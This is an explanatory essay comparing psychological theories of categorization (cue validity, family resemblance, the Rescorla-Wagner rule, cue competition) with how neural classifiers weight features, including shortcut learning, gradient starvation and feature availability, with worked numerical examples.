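# Cue validity, family resemblance and basic-level categories in neural classifiers

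## Categories, cues and classifiers

Psychologists took up cue validity, family resemblance and the basic level in the 1960s and 1970s to explain how people sort things into categories. Cue validity is the probability that an item belongs to a category given that it has some feature, such as the probability that an animal is a bird given that it has wings. Family resemblance is an overlap of features among the members of a category, with few or no features common to all of them. The basic level is the middle level of a hierarchy of categories, the one people prefer when they name things. Most people who see a chair in a kitchen call it a chair, although "furniture" and "kitchen chair" would also be correct.

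Computer programs called neural classifiers also sort things into categories. Each contains many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure tunes on labelled examples until the program assigns photographs, for instance, to categories such as "dog" and "cat" without being given a definition of either. The psychologists' measures concern features and categories rather than brains, so researchers can apply them to these programs too and check whether findings about people predict what the programs do.

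### Definitions and family resemblances

For a long time, theorists held that categories have definitions. Lupyan (2026), in *Categorization*, traces this tradition to Plato and Aristotle, for whom a thing either belonged to a category or did not. Smith and Medin (1981), in *The Classical View*, reconstruct the psychological version from three assumptions. First, a single summary description represents the whole class. Second, the features in that description are singly necessary, meaning that every member has each of them, and jointly sufficient, meaning that anything with all of them is a member. Third, the defining features of a category carry over to its subsets, so a robin has whatever features define a bird. A square fits this view because it can be defined as a closed figure with four equal sides and equal angles.

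Necessity here means more than being true of every member of a category. Smith and Medin imagine that no bachelor happens to wear a wedding band. Every bachelor would then lack a band, just as every bachelor is unmarried, but only being unmarried is part of what makes someone a bachelor.

The classical view is attractive because it is economical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), the same few components explain how a person acquires a concept, how they decide whether something falls under it, and what it refers to.

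Ludwig Wittgenstein attacked the view using the word "game". In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) he asks what board games, card games, ball games and the Olympic Games have in common, and tells the reader to look before insisting that there must be something. Patience involves no competition between players, a child throwing a ball at a wall and catching it neither wins nor loses, and skill at chess differs from skill at tennis. Games are instead connected by similarities that overlap and criss-cross, like the build, eye colour and gait of members of a family. He compares a concept to a thread whose strength comes from many overlapping fibres, none of which needs to run its whole length. Wittgenstein dismisses as playing with words the possible reply that all games share the property of having at least one feature from a long list. He says one could equally claim that something runs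 through the whole thread, namely the overlapping of its fibres.

Rosch and Mervis (1975) illustrate family resemblance with four items that have the elements AB, BC, CD and DE. Each item shares an element with a neighbour, but no element belongs to all four. Their experiments in *Family Resemblances* tie this structure to people's judgments.

Smith and Medin consider the argument weaker than its fame suggests. Saying that games have no defining features amounts in practice to saying that nobody has found them yet, and one good definition would refute it. People may also have looked for visible features when the definition depends on abstract or functional ones. Smith and Medin therefore treat the argument as a serious empirical complaint about slow progress, not as a disproof.

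Definitions also have trouble accounting for typicality, which is how good an example of its category people judge an item to be. Most people rate robins as more typical birds than penguins, in Lupyan's example. These judgments go along with differences in how fast people categorise items. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people confirm faster that apples are fruit than that plums are. A definition that apples and plums satisfy equally is consistent with this result but does not explain it.

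Still, graded judgments alone cannot show that a category lacks a definition. Geometry defines triangles exactly, yet Lupyan reports that people rate a triangle with three unequal sides as less typical than an equilateral one, and that some deny it is a "real" triangle. He also reads Wittgenstein more narrowly than many psychologists have. On his reading, Wittgenstein held that people impose a definition to suit the purpose at hand, not that something is a game if it resembles other games enough.

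This question can stay open, because the comparison with neural networks requires only the weaker finding that people categorize using features that are not necessary for membership. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, give the example of flight, which is characteristic of birds and typical of robins, although penguins cannot fly. If people use such features, one can ask how closely each one corresponds to category membership.

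### Measuring how well a feature predicts

A cue is a property of an item that a learner can use to predict the item's category. Corter and Gluck (1992), in *Explaining Basic Categories*, distinguish two probabilities that connect a cue with a category:

- Cue validity = P(category | feature), the probability that an item belongs to the category given that it has the feature.
- Category validity = P(feature | category), the probability that an item has the feature given that it belongs to the category.

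The two are easy to confuse and can differ a great deal. For example, in an invented sample of 1,000 animals, 200 are birds. Of these birds, 190 have wings, as do 110 of the other animals, such as bats and insects.

| | Wings | No wings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Other animals | 110 | 690 | 800 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Cue validity measures how well a feature identifies a category. In the column of winged animals, 190 of the 300 are birds, so the cue validity of wings for "bird" is 190/300 = 0.63, and someone who sees wings and guesses "bird" will be wrong more than a third of the time. Category validity measures how safely one can infer the feature once the category is known. In the row of birds, 190 of the 200 have wings, so the category validity is 190/200 = 0.95, and a guess that a bird has wings will almost always be right.

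By Bayes' rule, cue validity equals category validity multiplied by the share of birds in the sample and divided by the share of winged animals: 0.95 × 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.63. Cue validity therefore depends on which other animals are in the sample. Adding 400 winged insects lowers the cue validity of wings to 190/700 = 0.27, while the category validity stays at 0.95 because the birds are the same. A learner that has learned cue validities from one collection of animals may therefore be wrong about another.

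Other features show how the measures come apart. If all 1,000 animals have eyes, then eyes have a perfect category validity for "bird" and a cue validity of 200/1,000 = 0.20, which is just the share of birds in the sample. Seeing eyes gives no help at all. If every bird has feathers and nothing else does, feathers score 1 on both measures and behave like a classical defining feature. (The bachelors without wedding bands are a warning here, since a score of 1 does not make a feature part of a definition.)

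Cues also tend to occur together. Rosch (1978), in *Principles of Categorization*, points out that in the world as people perceive it, wings occur with feathers more often than with fur. The formula for cue validity takes one feature at a time, so it gives wings the same 0.63 whether or not the learner has already noticed the feathers. It does not specify how a learner divides credit among cues that occur together.

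A learner might store prototypes or exemplars. A prototype is a summary of a category, often the average of its members; for birds it might be something small that flies and sings. An exemplar is a single stored case, such as a particular pet canary, with which a new animal can be compared. Medin and Schaffer developed a theory in which people classify new items using only stored exemplars.

In a hierarchy of categories, Rosch calls the more general ones superordinate and the more specific ones subordinate, with the basic level between them. In her example, furniture is superordinate, chair is basic, and kitchen chair is subordinate.

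### A neural classifier from scratch

Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, builds a classifier of cats and dogs from its parts. The classifier receives a colour photograph of 100 by 100 pixels as 30,000 numbers, which give the amounts of red, green and blue in each pixel, and has to turn them into an answer, cat or dog.

It does so in layers. A layer consists of units, and each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function *f*:

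output = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

A common choice of *f* replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The network's representation of a photograph at a particular layer is the list of numbers that layer computes for the photograph.

The function *f* must be nonlinear. Otherwise any stack of layers reduces to a single weighted sum, which cannot draw certain distinctions. Hanada's example is "exclusive or", where a category contains the items that have exactly one of two features. If the four possible combinations are equally common, half the items with the first feature are members, and so are half the items without it. The same holds for the second feature, so neither feature has any value as a cue by itself. No single weighted sum separates members from non-members, but two layers can. One unit responds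 when at least one feature is present, another responds unless both are present, and an output unit responds only when both of those units do. A network with several layers can therefore use a combination of features that do not predict membership individually.

Hanada explains that the useful features in a network that classifies animal photographs range from edges, through fur textures and ear shapes, to motifs such as a round face. The network has to learn these features during training, whereas in most psychological experiments the experimenter chooses the features and makes them obvious.

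The last layer produces one score for each category, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all:

*p*(category *j*) = *e*^(score *j*) / sum of *e*^(score) over all categories

Scores of 2 for dog, 1 for cat and 0 for horse give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities are always positive and add up to 1.

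Training begins with a measure of error, called the loss. Cho (2025), in *Machine Learning*, describes cross-entropy as more or less the standard loss for neural networks. When each photograph has one correct label, cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that label. The loss is 0.41 if the photograph in the example shows a dog, and 2.41 if it shows a horse, which the network gave a probability of only 0.09.

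Gradient descent then lowers the loss. For each weight, the training procedure works out how the loss would change if the weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss

Hanada compares this to finding the bottom of a valley in the dark by letting a ball roll a little, stopping it, and letting it roll again. The ball may come to rest in a hollow that is not the lowest point. In practice, the procedure usually computes each step from a small random batch of examples, which requires less computation and can free the ball from a bad hollow. Hanada gives the example of a training set with several pictures of Siberian huskies in snow. These pictures can create a hollow that corresponds to the misleading pattern "snow means dog", and the hollow disappears whenever a batch leaves them out.

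A network can reach a low loss on its training examples by memorizing them, so engineers set some labelled examples aside as a test set. Usually they split one collection at random, so the test photographs are new to the network but come from the same source as the training photographs. Any accidental pattern in the collection, such as snow behind the huskies, then appears in both sets. A harder test uses data that differ systematically from the training data.

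*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy problem in which a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its performance fell to random guessing when the researchers broke the link between shape and position. It had learned where the stars were and nothing useful about their shape. Geirhos and colleagues use the term "shortcut" for a rule that works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change.

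In the training pictures, shape and position both predicted the label perfectly, so cue validity could not favour either. If the four corners were equally common, neither "top" nor "right" predicted anything alone; only the combination did, as in "exclusive or". Geirhos and colleagues add that a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position in an image, could not have used position as a shortcut. The choice of cue therefore depended on the network's design as well as on the data.

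### What the comparison can test

People and neural classifiers both infer categories from features that predict them imperfectly, and the features a learner relies on determine how it classifies cases unlike those it learned from. Animals, like machines, can learn shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint, though they seemed to be using subtle differences of colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The story came from a personal communication and is weak evidence, but the pattern is familiar to comparative psychologists, who call it unintended cue learning.

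A direct comparison is difficult because cue validity presupposes a list of features, and the lists in the classic studies came from people. Rosch grew uneasy about this because people who list "seat" as an attribute of a chair seem to need the idea of a chair before they can pick out the seat, and a piano is "large" only in comparison with other furniture. A network that receives 30,000 pixel values has no such list. To measure the cue validity of wings for a network, a researcher must first establish that something in its representation corresponds to wings.

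It helps to keep three questions apart, because the answer to one does not settle the others.

The validity of cues cannot alone determine how a network weights them. In the case of the stars and moons, two cues were perfectly valid and the network used only one. Experiments are needed to find out whether the weights follow validity when cues differ in it, and what else affects them.

A neural classifier might organize categories as people do, even though its training labels usually treat every bird as equally a bird and often name only one level of a hierarchy. Its representations might place robins nearer the centre of the bird category than penguins, or keep dogs closer to cats than to chairs. Lupyan reports that large language models, which are networks trained almost entirely on text, reproduce human-like ratings of typicality. This is limited evidence about image classifiers, because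 the text already records how people talk about robins and penguins, while an image classifier has only photographs and their labels.

A network and a person can each classify nine items in ten correctly and fail on entirely different ones. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognize cows on grass but miss a cow on a beach. People are also quicker to recognize an object in its expected setting, but their accuracy falls much less when that setting is missing. A classifier given only a photograph has to rely on appearance, whereas people can disregard it altogether. When told that a surgeon has altered a dog to look like a raccoon, most adults, and even children, still call it a dog.

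## How learning from error turns cue validity into weights

Cue validity describes a feature taken alone, but a network adds the feature's weight to other weights to produce an answer. The best weight for a feature therefore depends on which other features tend to occur with it, so weight and cue validity are different quantities.

### Adding up independent evidence

Suppose that knowing a bird has one feature does not change the chance that it has another, and that the same is true of animals that are not birds. The two features are then independent cues, and evidence from them adds up if one works with log odds. The odds of "bird" are the probability that an animal is a bird divided by the probability that it is not. Bayes' rule becomes:

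log odds of "bird" = ln(P(bird) / P(not bird)) + the weights of the features seen

weight of a feature = ln(P(feature | bird) / P(feature | not bird))

Statisticians call this weight the log likelihood ratio. In the invented sample of 1,000 animals, 95% of the birds and 13.75% of the other animals have wings, so the weight of wings is ln(0.95/0.1375) = 1.933. Before anyone looks at the animal, the log odds of "bird" are ln(200/800) = −1.386. Seeing wings adds 1.933, which raises the log odds to 0.547. This corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + *e*^−0.547) = 0.63, the cue validity of wings in the table.

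A cue's weight is related to its cue validity, but only the cue validity depends on how common birds are in the sample. Eyes have a cue validity of 0.20 in this sample and a weight of zero, since all the birds and all the other animals have them. If half the sample were birds and the other percentages stayed the same, the cue validity of wings would rise to 0.87, but their weight would still be 1.93, because the base rate of birds enters the sum separately.

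A second independent cue adds its own weight. If 40% of birds sing and 5% of the other animals do, singing has a weight of ln(0.40/0.05) = 2.08, and an animal that has wings and sings is a bird with probability 0.93. Counting gives the same probability, because the sample should contain 76 winged birds that sing and 5.5 other winged animals that sing.

Missing features are evidence too. The absence of wings gets a weight of ln(0.05/0.8625) = −2.85. But many networks have one input per feature, set to 1 if the feature is present and 0 if absent, and an input of 0 adds nothing to the total. Such a network has to include the evidence from absence in its bias. After training to completion on the table, it has a bias of −4.23 and a weight of 4.78 on wings. Its output for winged animals is still 0.63, although the weight is more than twice as large as before and the animals are the same.

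Real cues are seldom independent. If we replace "wings" with two inputs, "left wing" and "right wing", in a world where every animal has both or neither, calculating the weights separately gives 1.93 for each. For an animal with both wings, the sum −1.386 + 1.933 + 1.933 yields a probability of 0.92, which is too high because it counts the same evidence twice. The animals with two wings are the same 190 birds and 110 others as before, so the probability is still 0.63.

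Training both weights together avoids the mistake. The network's output depends only on their sum, and the sum that minimizes the loss is still 1.93. If both weights start at zero and change at the same rate, each ends at about 0.97. But 1.93 and 0 would fit the animals equally well, as would 3 and −1.07. A feature with a cue validity of 0.63 can therefore have a large, small or negative weight in a trained network.

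### The same rule in animals and networks

A learner has to compare its combined prediction with what happened in order to train its weights together. Psychologists and engineers independently developed almost the same rule for this.

The psychologists' version comes from conditioning, in which an animal learns that a signal such as a light predicts an event such as a shock. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that the strength *V* of the association between a signal and the event changes on each trial by

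change in *V* = *α* × *β* × (*λ* − sum of *V* over all signals present)

Here *α* is the salience of the signal, *β* sets the speed of learning, and *λ* is the greatest strength the event can support, or zero if the event does not occur. The bracket holds the gap between what happened and what all the signals together predicted, so the same error changes the strength of every signal present.

Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff had published a rule for adjusting networks in 1960, which engineers call the delta rule or the least-mean-squares rule:

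change in weight = *β* × (target − output) × input

In the delta rule, the output is the sum of the weighted inputs. *From Conditioning to Category Learning* (Gluck and Bower, 1988) explains that this rule becomes the Rescorla-Wagner rule if *V* is the weight, *λ* is the target, and each input is 1 when its signal is present and 0 when it is absent. Gluck and Bower credit this match to Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. The Rescorla-Wagner rule also allows learning to run at different speeds on trials with and without the event. Gradient descent on cross-entropy changes the weights of a network's last layer as the delta rule does, except that a probability replaces the raw output.

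Rescorla and Wagner wanted to explain blocking. Leon Kamin had taught animals that a light predicted a shock, and then presented the light and a tone together before the shock. The animals learned almost nothing about the tone. Control animals that had never seen the light by itself did learn about the tone, although it preceded the shock equally reliably for both groups.

The rule reproduces this result. Let *λ* be 1 and let *α* × *β* be 0.2 for both signals. On the first trial with the light alone, the error is 1, so the light's strength rises by 0.2. On the second, the error is 0.8 and the strength rises by 0.16. After 20 trials it is 0.988. When the tone is added, the remaining error is only 0.012, and the tone gains a fifth of that. For a control animal, both signals start at zero, so the first error is 1 and the tone gains 0.2.

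| Trials with light and tone | Strength of tone after training on the light | Strength of tone without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.320 |
| 3 | 0.005 | 0.392 |
| Many | 0.006 | 0.500 |

During these trials the tone and the light always appear together, like the right and left wings. The total weight settles at 1 for both animals, and the order of training determines how much of it each signal gets.

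Where cues overlap only partly, the final weights no longer depend on the order. Gluck and Bower derive them for a network without a bias, whose target is 1 for members of the category and 0 for everything else. With two cues, A and B, the weight of A settles at

(P(category | A) − P(category | B) × P(B | A)) / (1 − P(A | B) × P(B | A))

The numerator in the formula for A's weight is the cue validity of A minus the cue validity of B multiplied by how often B accompanies A. If the cues never occur together, each cue's weight equals its cue validity. If both have a cue validity of 0.6 and each accompanies the other half the time, both weights drop to 0.3/0.75 = 0.4. If the cues are exact copies, the denominator is zero and the weights have no unique solution, but a network whose weights start at zero will reach the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which divides the weight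 equally between the two cues.

In cue competition, learning about one cue reduces learning about another that occurs with it. The Rescorla-Wagner rule gets some of animal learning wrong. For instance, it implies that a signal for the absence of a shock will lose its effect if the animal keeps encountering it without a shock.

### A rare disease and a common one

Gluck and Bower tested whether people who learn categories show the same competition. Nineteen participants diagnosed 250 invented patients one at a time, and saw the correct disease after each answer. A quarter of the patients had a rare disease and the rest had a common one. The four possible symptoms were bloody nose, stomach cramps, puffy eyes and discoloured gums, which occurred with respective probabilities of 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 in the rare disease, and 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 in the common one. The paper numbers the symptoms,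 and the names here follow the order of its list. The computer left out patients who had no symptoms.

A bloody nose was three times as likely in the rare disease as in the common one, but the common disease had three times as many patients. Exactly half of the patients with a bloody nose therefore had the rare disease. A learner that tracked the cue validity of each symptom would give a bloody nose a validity of 0.50 for the rare disease.

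With a target of +1 for the rare disease and −1 for the common one, the delta rule instead gives a bloody nose a weight of +0.43. Once learning has settled, the errors on patients with bloody noses must average zero. These patients are split evenly between the two diseases, so their targets average zero, and their outputs must too. But they often have other symptoms, especially discoloured gums, whose weights are negative. On average, the other symptoms add −0.43 to these patients' outputs, so the weight of a bloody nose must be +0.43 to bring the average to zero.

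After training, the experimenters asked what percentage of all patients with a given symptom would have each disease. The table gives the mean estimates for the rare disease.

| Symptom | True probability of rare disease | True probability if no other symptom | Weight under the delta rule | People's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloody nose | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Stomach cramps | 0.31 | 0.34 | −0.04 | 0.46 |
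| Puffy eyes | 0.20 | 0.18 | −0.31 | 0.34 |
| Discoloured gums | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.77 | 0.22 |

People put the probability of the rare disease given a bloody nose at 0.67, well above the true 0.50. A bloody nose was the only symptom they took to favour the rare disease, as predicted from the signs of the weights.

The third column, for patients with no other symptom, suggests another explanation: participants who read "bloody nose" may have pictured a patient with only a bloody nose. The correct probability of the rare disease for that patient is 0.67, since the absence of discoloured gums is evidence against the common disease. Gluck and Bower respond to this explanation with results for the other three symptoms. Participants chose the rare disease for 25% of patients with only stomach cramps, 15% of those with only puffy eyes and 3% of those with only discoloured gums. Their estimates of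 the probability of the rare disease given each symptom were higher, at 46%, 34% and 22%, so they do not seem to have been picturing patients with only that symptom.

Their second experiment provides a sharper test, although they designed it to look for cue competition. For 34 new participants, stomach cramps became a strong sign of the rare disease (with probability 0.9, against 0.1 in the common one), and puffy eyes became an equally strong sign of the common disease. The true probability of the rare disease given a bloody nose was still 0.50. For a patient with no other symptoms it was still 0.67, because the missing cramps and the missing puffy eyes cancel each other out. If people had been picturing that patient, their estimate should have stayed the same, but it fell to 0.54. The delta rule had predicted a fall, with the weight for the bloody nose dropping from 0.43 to 0.18.

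The second experiment also bears on another explanation, that people learned the true probabilities but gave too little weight to the base rates when asked for an estimate. This would account for the first set of answers fairly well, since they lie between the true values and the values someone would give if they ignored base rates (0.75 for a bloody nose). But the base rates were the same in both experiments, so this explanation does not readily account for the fall in the estimates. The statistical evidence for the fall is modest, because it was significant on a one-tailed test but would have narrowly missed the usual threshold on a two-tailed one. Gluck and Bower add that later experiments suggested nearly all participants understood the difference between a patient who has only one symptom and a patient whose other symptoms are unknown, but they describe these experiments in one sentence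 and report no data.

Learners may also confuse cue validity with category validity, or discard the latter. In unpublished data that Gluck and Bower mention, people who had learned how strongly features predicted a category gave the same values when asked for the reverse probabilities. They also describe a 1987 dissertation by J. MacMillan, in which people grossly underestimated how common a symptom was among patients with a disease if it was equally common among everyone else. Such a symptom doesn't help predict the disease, so someone learning from prediction errors has little reason to remember how common it is.

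### Where the simple network fails

The simple network was less successful at predicting choices from patients' full symptom patterns. Four symptoms make 15 possible patterns with at least one symptom. For each pattern, Gluck and Bower compared people's choices during the last 50 trials with predictions from the network, whose output was converted into probabilities, and from probability matching, in which a learner chooses the rare disease as often as it has occurred with that pattern. Probability matching's predictions correlated 0.99 with people's choices and were off by 0.03 on average, while the network's correlated 0.94 and were off by 0.07. For patients with all four symptoms, the true probability of the rare disease was 0.25 and people chose it 27% of the time, but the network predicted 10%.

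People therefore knew something about whole patterns that the four weights did not capture. The network also cannot distinguish an absent symptom from an unchecked one, since both give an input of 0, but people answered differently in the two cases. Adding a constant input, which acts like a bias, made the predicted estimates about twice as inaccurate and associated stomach cramps with the rare disease. The version that matched people best had no bias, whereas neural classifiers normally do.

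The coding of the inputs also mattered. A third experiment, with 36 students, replaced each missing symptom with its opposite, such as diarrhoea with constipation. The data contradicted the predictions of a network with one input for each pair of opposites, and a network with eight separate inputs did better. Any comparison of people with a network tests both the learning rule and the choice of features.

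One remedy is to add combinations of features as extra cues. In *A Configural-Cue Network Model of Animal and Human Associative Learning*, Gluck, Bower and Hee (1989) gave the network an input for every pair of features in addition to the single features. A small white square, for example, also turned on "small and white", "small and square" and "white and square". With these inputs, the same delta rule can learn "exclusive or" without a hidden layer. They applied the network to an experiment by Medin and Schwanenflugel in which people found one set of categories easier to learn than another, even though no weighted sum of single features could separate the categories in the easier set. The network with only single features never mastered the easier set, but the network with pairs learned both sets and, like the people, learned the easier one faster.

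Other work questions whether the delta rule causes cue competition. *Cue Competition Effects*, published in *Psychological Science*, reports an experiment in which people predicted a quantity from cues. Making one cue more valid reduced the effect of another, although the two were statistically independent. In an ordinary linear regression with a constant term, a cue's coefficient does not depend on the validity of cues uncorrelated with it. People may therefore show more competition than a fully trained linear network with a constant term would.

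Melz, Cheng and colleagues (1993), in *Cue competition in human categorization*, raise a related problem about simulations by David Shanks. Shanks had found cue competition in people and reported that a Rescorla-Wagner network reproduced it once its weights had settled. Melz and colleagues calculated where the weights should settle and found that Shanks's final weights were different in two of the simulations, apparently because training had stopped too early. The correct final weights departed systematically from what people had learned. The finding of cue competition in people still stands, but the model's agreement with it was partly a result of incomplete training.

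Melz and colleagues prefer an account based on contingency, which is the difference between how often an outcome occurs with a cue and how often it occurs without it. They propose that people calculate this difference within a selected set of cases. In Kamin's experiment, for example, one could compare the light and tone together with the light alone. A shock follows every time in both cases, so the tone's contingency is zero. This explains blocking without any gradual adjustment of weights. The criticism of Shanks does not apply to Gluck and Bower, who calculated their final weights directly, but their participants may not have finished learning after 250 patients.

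### Gradient starvation in deep networks

In a deep network, a shared error can prevent some features from forming at all. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) illustrates this with a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can predict all the moves by finding the arrows, which leaves almost no error from which it could learn chess.

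Training with cross-entropy has an effect similar to blocking. The update an example makes to the weights is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. If an easy feature raises *p* from 0.50 to 0.99, this factor falls from 0.50 to 0.01, so the example's updates to the weights on its other features become fifty times smaller.

This happens even if nobody trains the easy feature first. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, if two signals always occur together and *α* × *β* is 0.20 for one and 0.05 for the other, they end up with strengths of 0.8 and 0.2. Pavlov observed the effect in animals and called it overshadowing. In a network, the counterpart to salience is availability, which is how easily the network can extract a feature from its input.

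The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), where the more frequent feature has the advantage. In the paper's simplified setting, every example of a class contains one feature and only some contain a second. The common feature reduces the error so much that the network learns the rarer one more slowly. Slow learning alone might just mean that the network needs more training, which was the difficulty with Shanks's simulations.

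Pezeshki and colleagues make a stronger claim because they define starvation by the network's responses at the end of training. In their definition, one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens for two features of unequal strength whose learning is slightly coupled, in a network trained on two categories with cross-entropy and a penalty on large weights. The proof assumes the network is so wide that its output is effectively a linear function of its weights. The "features" are directions in a mathematical space and need not correspond to anything as recognizable as wings.

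A small experiment shows the effect outside the proof's assumptions. The researchers trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two interlocking crescents of points. When no straight line could separate them, the network learned a curved boundary that used both horizontal and vertical position. When the researchers moved the crescents apart to leave a thin gap, the network relied on horizontal position alone, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, a different optimizer and several standard precautions against overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

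Their remedy, spectral decoupling, penalizes large outputs instead of large weights. This prevents the network from becoming certain enough to eliminate the error, and the error that remains lets it keep learning the other features.

One test of spectral decoupling used handwritten digits coloured red or green. The task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels were wrong, so shape could predict the label at most 75% of the time. Colour agreed with the label in 90% of one half of the training data, 80% of the other half, and only 10% of the test data. An ordinary network scored 23.7% on the test data, and one trained with spectral decoupling scored 68.4%.

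This result is weaker evidence of starvation than it looks. Colour was the more valid cue in training, at about 85%. Its ideal weight is ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73, against ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 for shape, so a learner with perfect weights would follow colour whenever the two disagreed and would score 10% on the test. The ordinary network's failure is roughly what the cue validities predict. The researchers also acknowledge that they used the test data to choose their settings. The network's confidence is a better sign of trouble, because when they removed the digits and left only the colour, the ordinary network was almost completely certain of its answers, although colour had been wrong for about 15% of the training examples.

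Classifying hair as blond or dark in photographs of celebrities provides a fairer test, because the neglected feature, hair colour, defines the label. Only 0.85% of the 162,000 training pictures showed blond men, so a person's gender also predicted the answer fairly well. An ordinary network classified 94.6% of the test pictures correctly but only 40.4% of the blond men. A variant of spectral decoupling lowered the overall figure to 91.6% but raised the figure for blond men to 83.2%. Starvation can explain why the ordinary network made so little use of hair colour for these men, which cue validity cannot. However, the improvement may not come only from reducing starvation, because the variant had four settings that the researchers tuned separately, and a penalty on large outputs may help a rare group for other reasons.

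## Why networks favour cues that are easy to extract

When two cues predict a category equally well, a trained network can still rely on only one of them. In 2020 Shah and colleagues joined pictures of handwritten digits to pictures of vehicles. Every example in one category combined a 0 with a car, and every example in the other combined a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the category. According to *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), the trained networks' answers depended entirely on the digit. Replacing the vehicle did not change them, even in larger networks or after several standard precautions.

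The digit and the vehicle both had a cue validity of 1, so validity cannot explain the result. The usual explanation is that the digit was more available, meaning that a network could extract it more easily from the pixels. But this explanation is circular if "available" only means that a network ends up using the feature. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* by building data in which they fixed the availability of each feature before training.

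### Setting predictivity and availability separately

Each of their examples starts from two hidden numbers, a "core" feature and a "shortcut" feature. Both numbers tend to be positive in one category and negative in the other. A feature's predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the label. Because the two categories are equally common, predictivity is also the cue validity of a positive value. The numbers vary around their category averages with a standard deviation of 1, so an average 1.28 away from zero gives a predictivity of 0.90, and an average 1.04 away gives 0.85.

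The network never receives the two numbers themselves. The procedure turns each one into a list of 100 values and adds the lists together:

input = *a*₁*z*₁*w*₁ + *a*₂*z*₂*w*₂

Here *z*₁ is the shortcut, *z*₂ is the core feature, and each *w* is a random list of fixed length. Hermann and colleagues change availability in two ways:

- Amplification (*a*) multiplies a feature's list by a constant, so that the feature accounts for more of the variation in the input. It stands for a feature that is large, or that occurs in many places at once.
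- Nesting passes a feature's list through several layers of a random nonlinear network before the lists are added. The classifier has to undo those layers to recover the feature.

The trained network then classifies 900 combinations of the two features. Its reliance on the shortcut is 1 if its answers follow the shortcut alone, −1 if they follow the core feature alone, and 0 if they follow both equally.

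shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

The subtraction is necessary because the optimal classifier also uses the shortcut. If the core feature has a predictivity of 0.90, the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85, and the two correlate at 0.6 within each category, the optimal classifier weights the core feature about 2.5 times as heavily as the shortcut. It is right 90.7% of the time, compared with 85% for the shortcut alone.

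The standard network in these experiments had eight layers of 128 units and learned from 3,200 examples. When both features had a predictivity of 0.90, it relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, it relied more on the shortcut even when the shortcut was less predictive. One example network from Hermann and colleagues had a shortcut bias of 0.53.

The network's design also affected the bias. Adding layers increased it when the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85 and was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature. In a smaller network, nonlinear units produced more bias than linear ones when the features were equally predictive and the amplification ratio was 32. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to create a bias, while linear models showed relatively little. As expected, when both features had the same amplification, networks favoured the one nested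 under fewer layers.

Hermann and colleagues repeated the test with images of a circle and a square, whose colours depended on the two hidden numbers. ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, relied too much on the circle when it had four times the square's area, even if the square's colour was more predictive.

Photographs gave similar results. In the Waterbirds dataset, the task is to tell water birds from land birds when both are pasted onto pictures of water or land. The birds predicted the label 99% of the time. As the backgrounds became more predictive, the network's accuracy on birds in the wrong setting fell much further than an optimal classifier's would have. Making the birds larger, deleting patches of the background or turning it grey raised that accuracy. This second result is the better evidence for availability, because these changes don't affect how well the background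 predicts the label.

### One cue at twice the scale

The effect of amplification is easiest to follow in a linear model with two inputs, one always twice the other. When the small input is 1, the large one is 2 and the correct output is 1. The weights start at zero and change by the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.1. A cue's contribution to the output is its weight multiplied by its input.

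| Trials | Weight of small cue | Weight of large cue | Contribution of small cue | Contribution of large cue | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.150 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.600 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.350 | 0.175 | 0.700 | 0.125 |
| Many | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0 |

The large cue contributes four times as much to the output as the small one throughout training. Scale affects a cue's contribution twice, because a larger input makes its weight grow faster and then multiplies that weight in the output. If the cues later disagree, with the small one at 1 and the large one at −2, the output is 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.6, which has the same sign as the large cue.

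This is compatible with the finding that linear models show little bias, because the core feature and the shortcut in those experiments were not copies of each other. When each cue has some random variation of its own, only one combination of weights minimizes the squared error. In that combination, doubling a cue's scale halves its weight, so its contribution stays the same.

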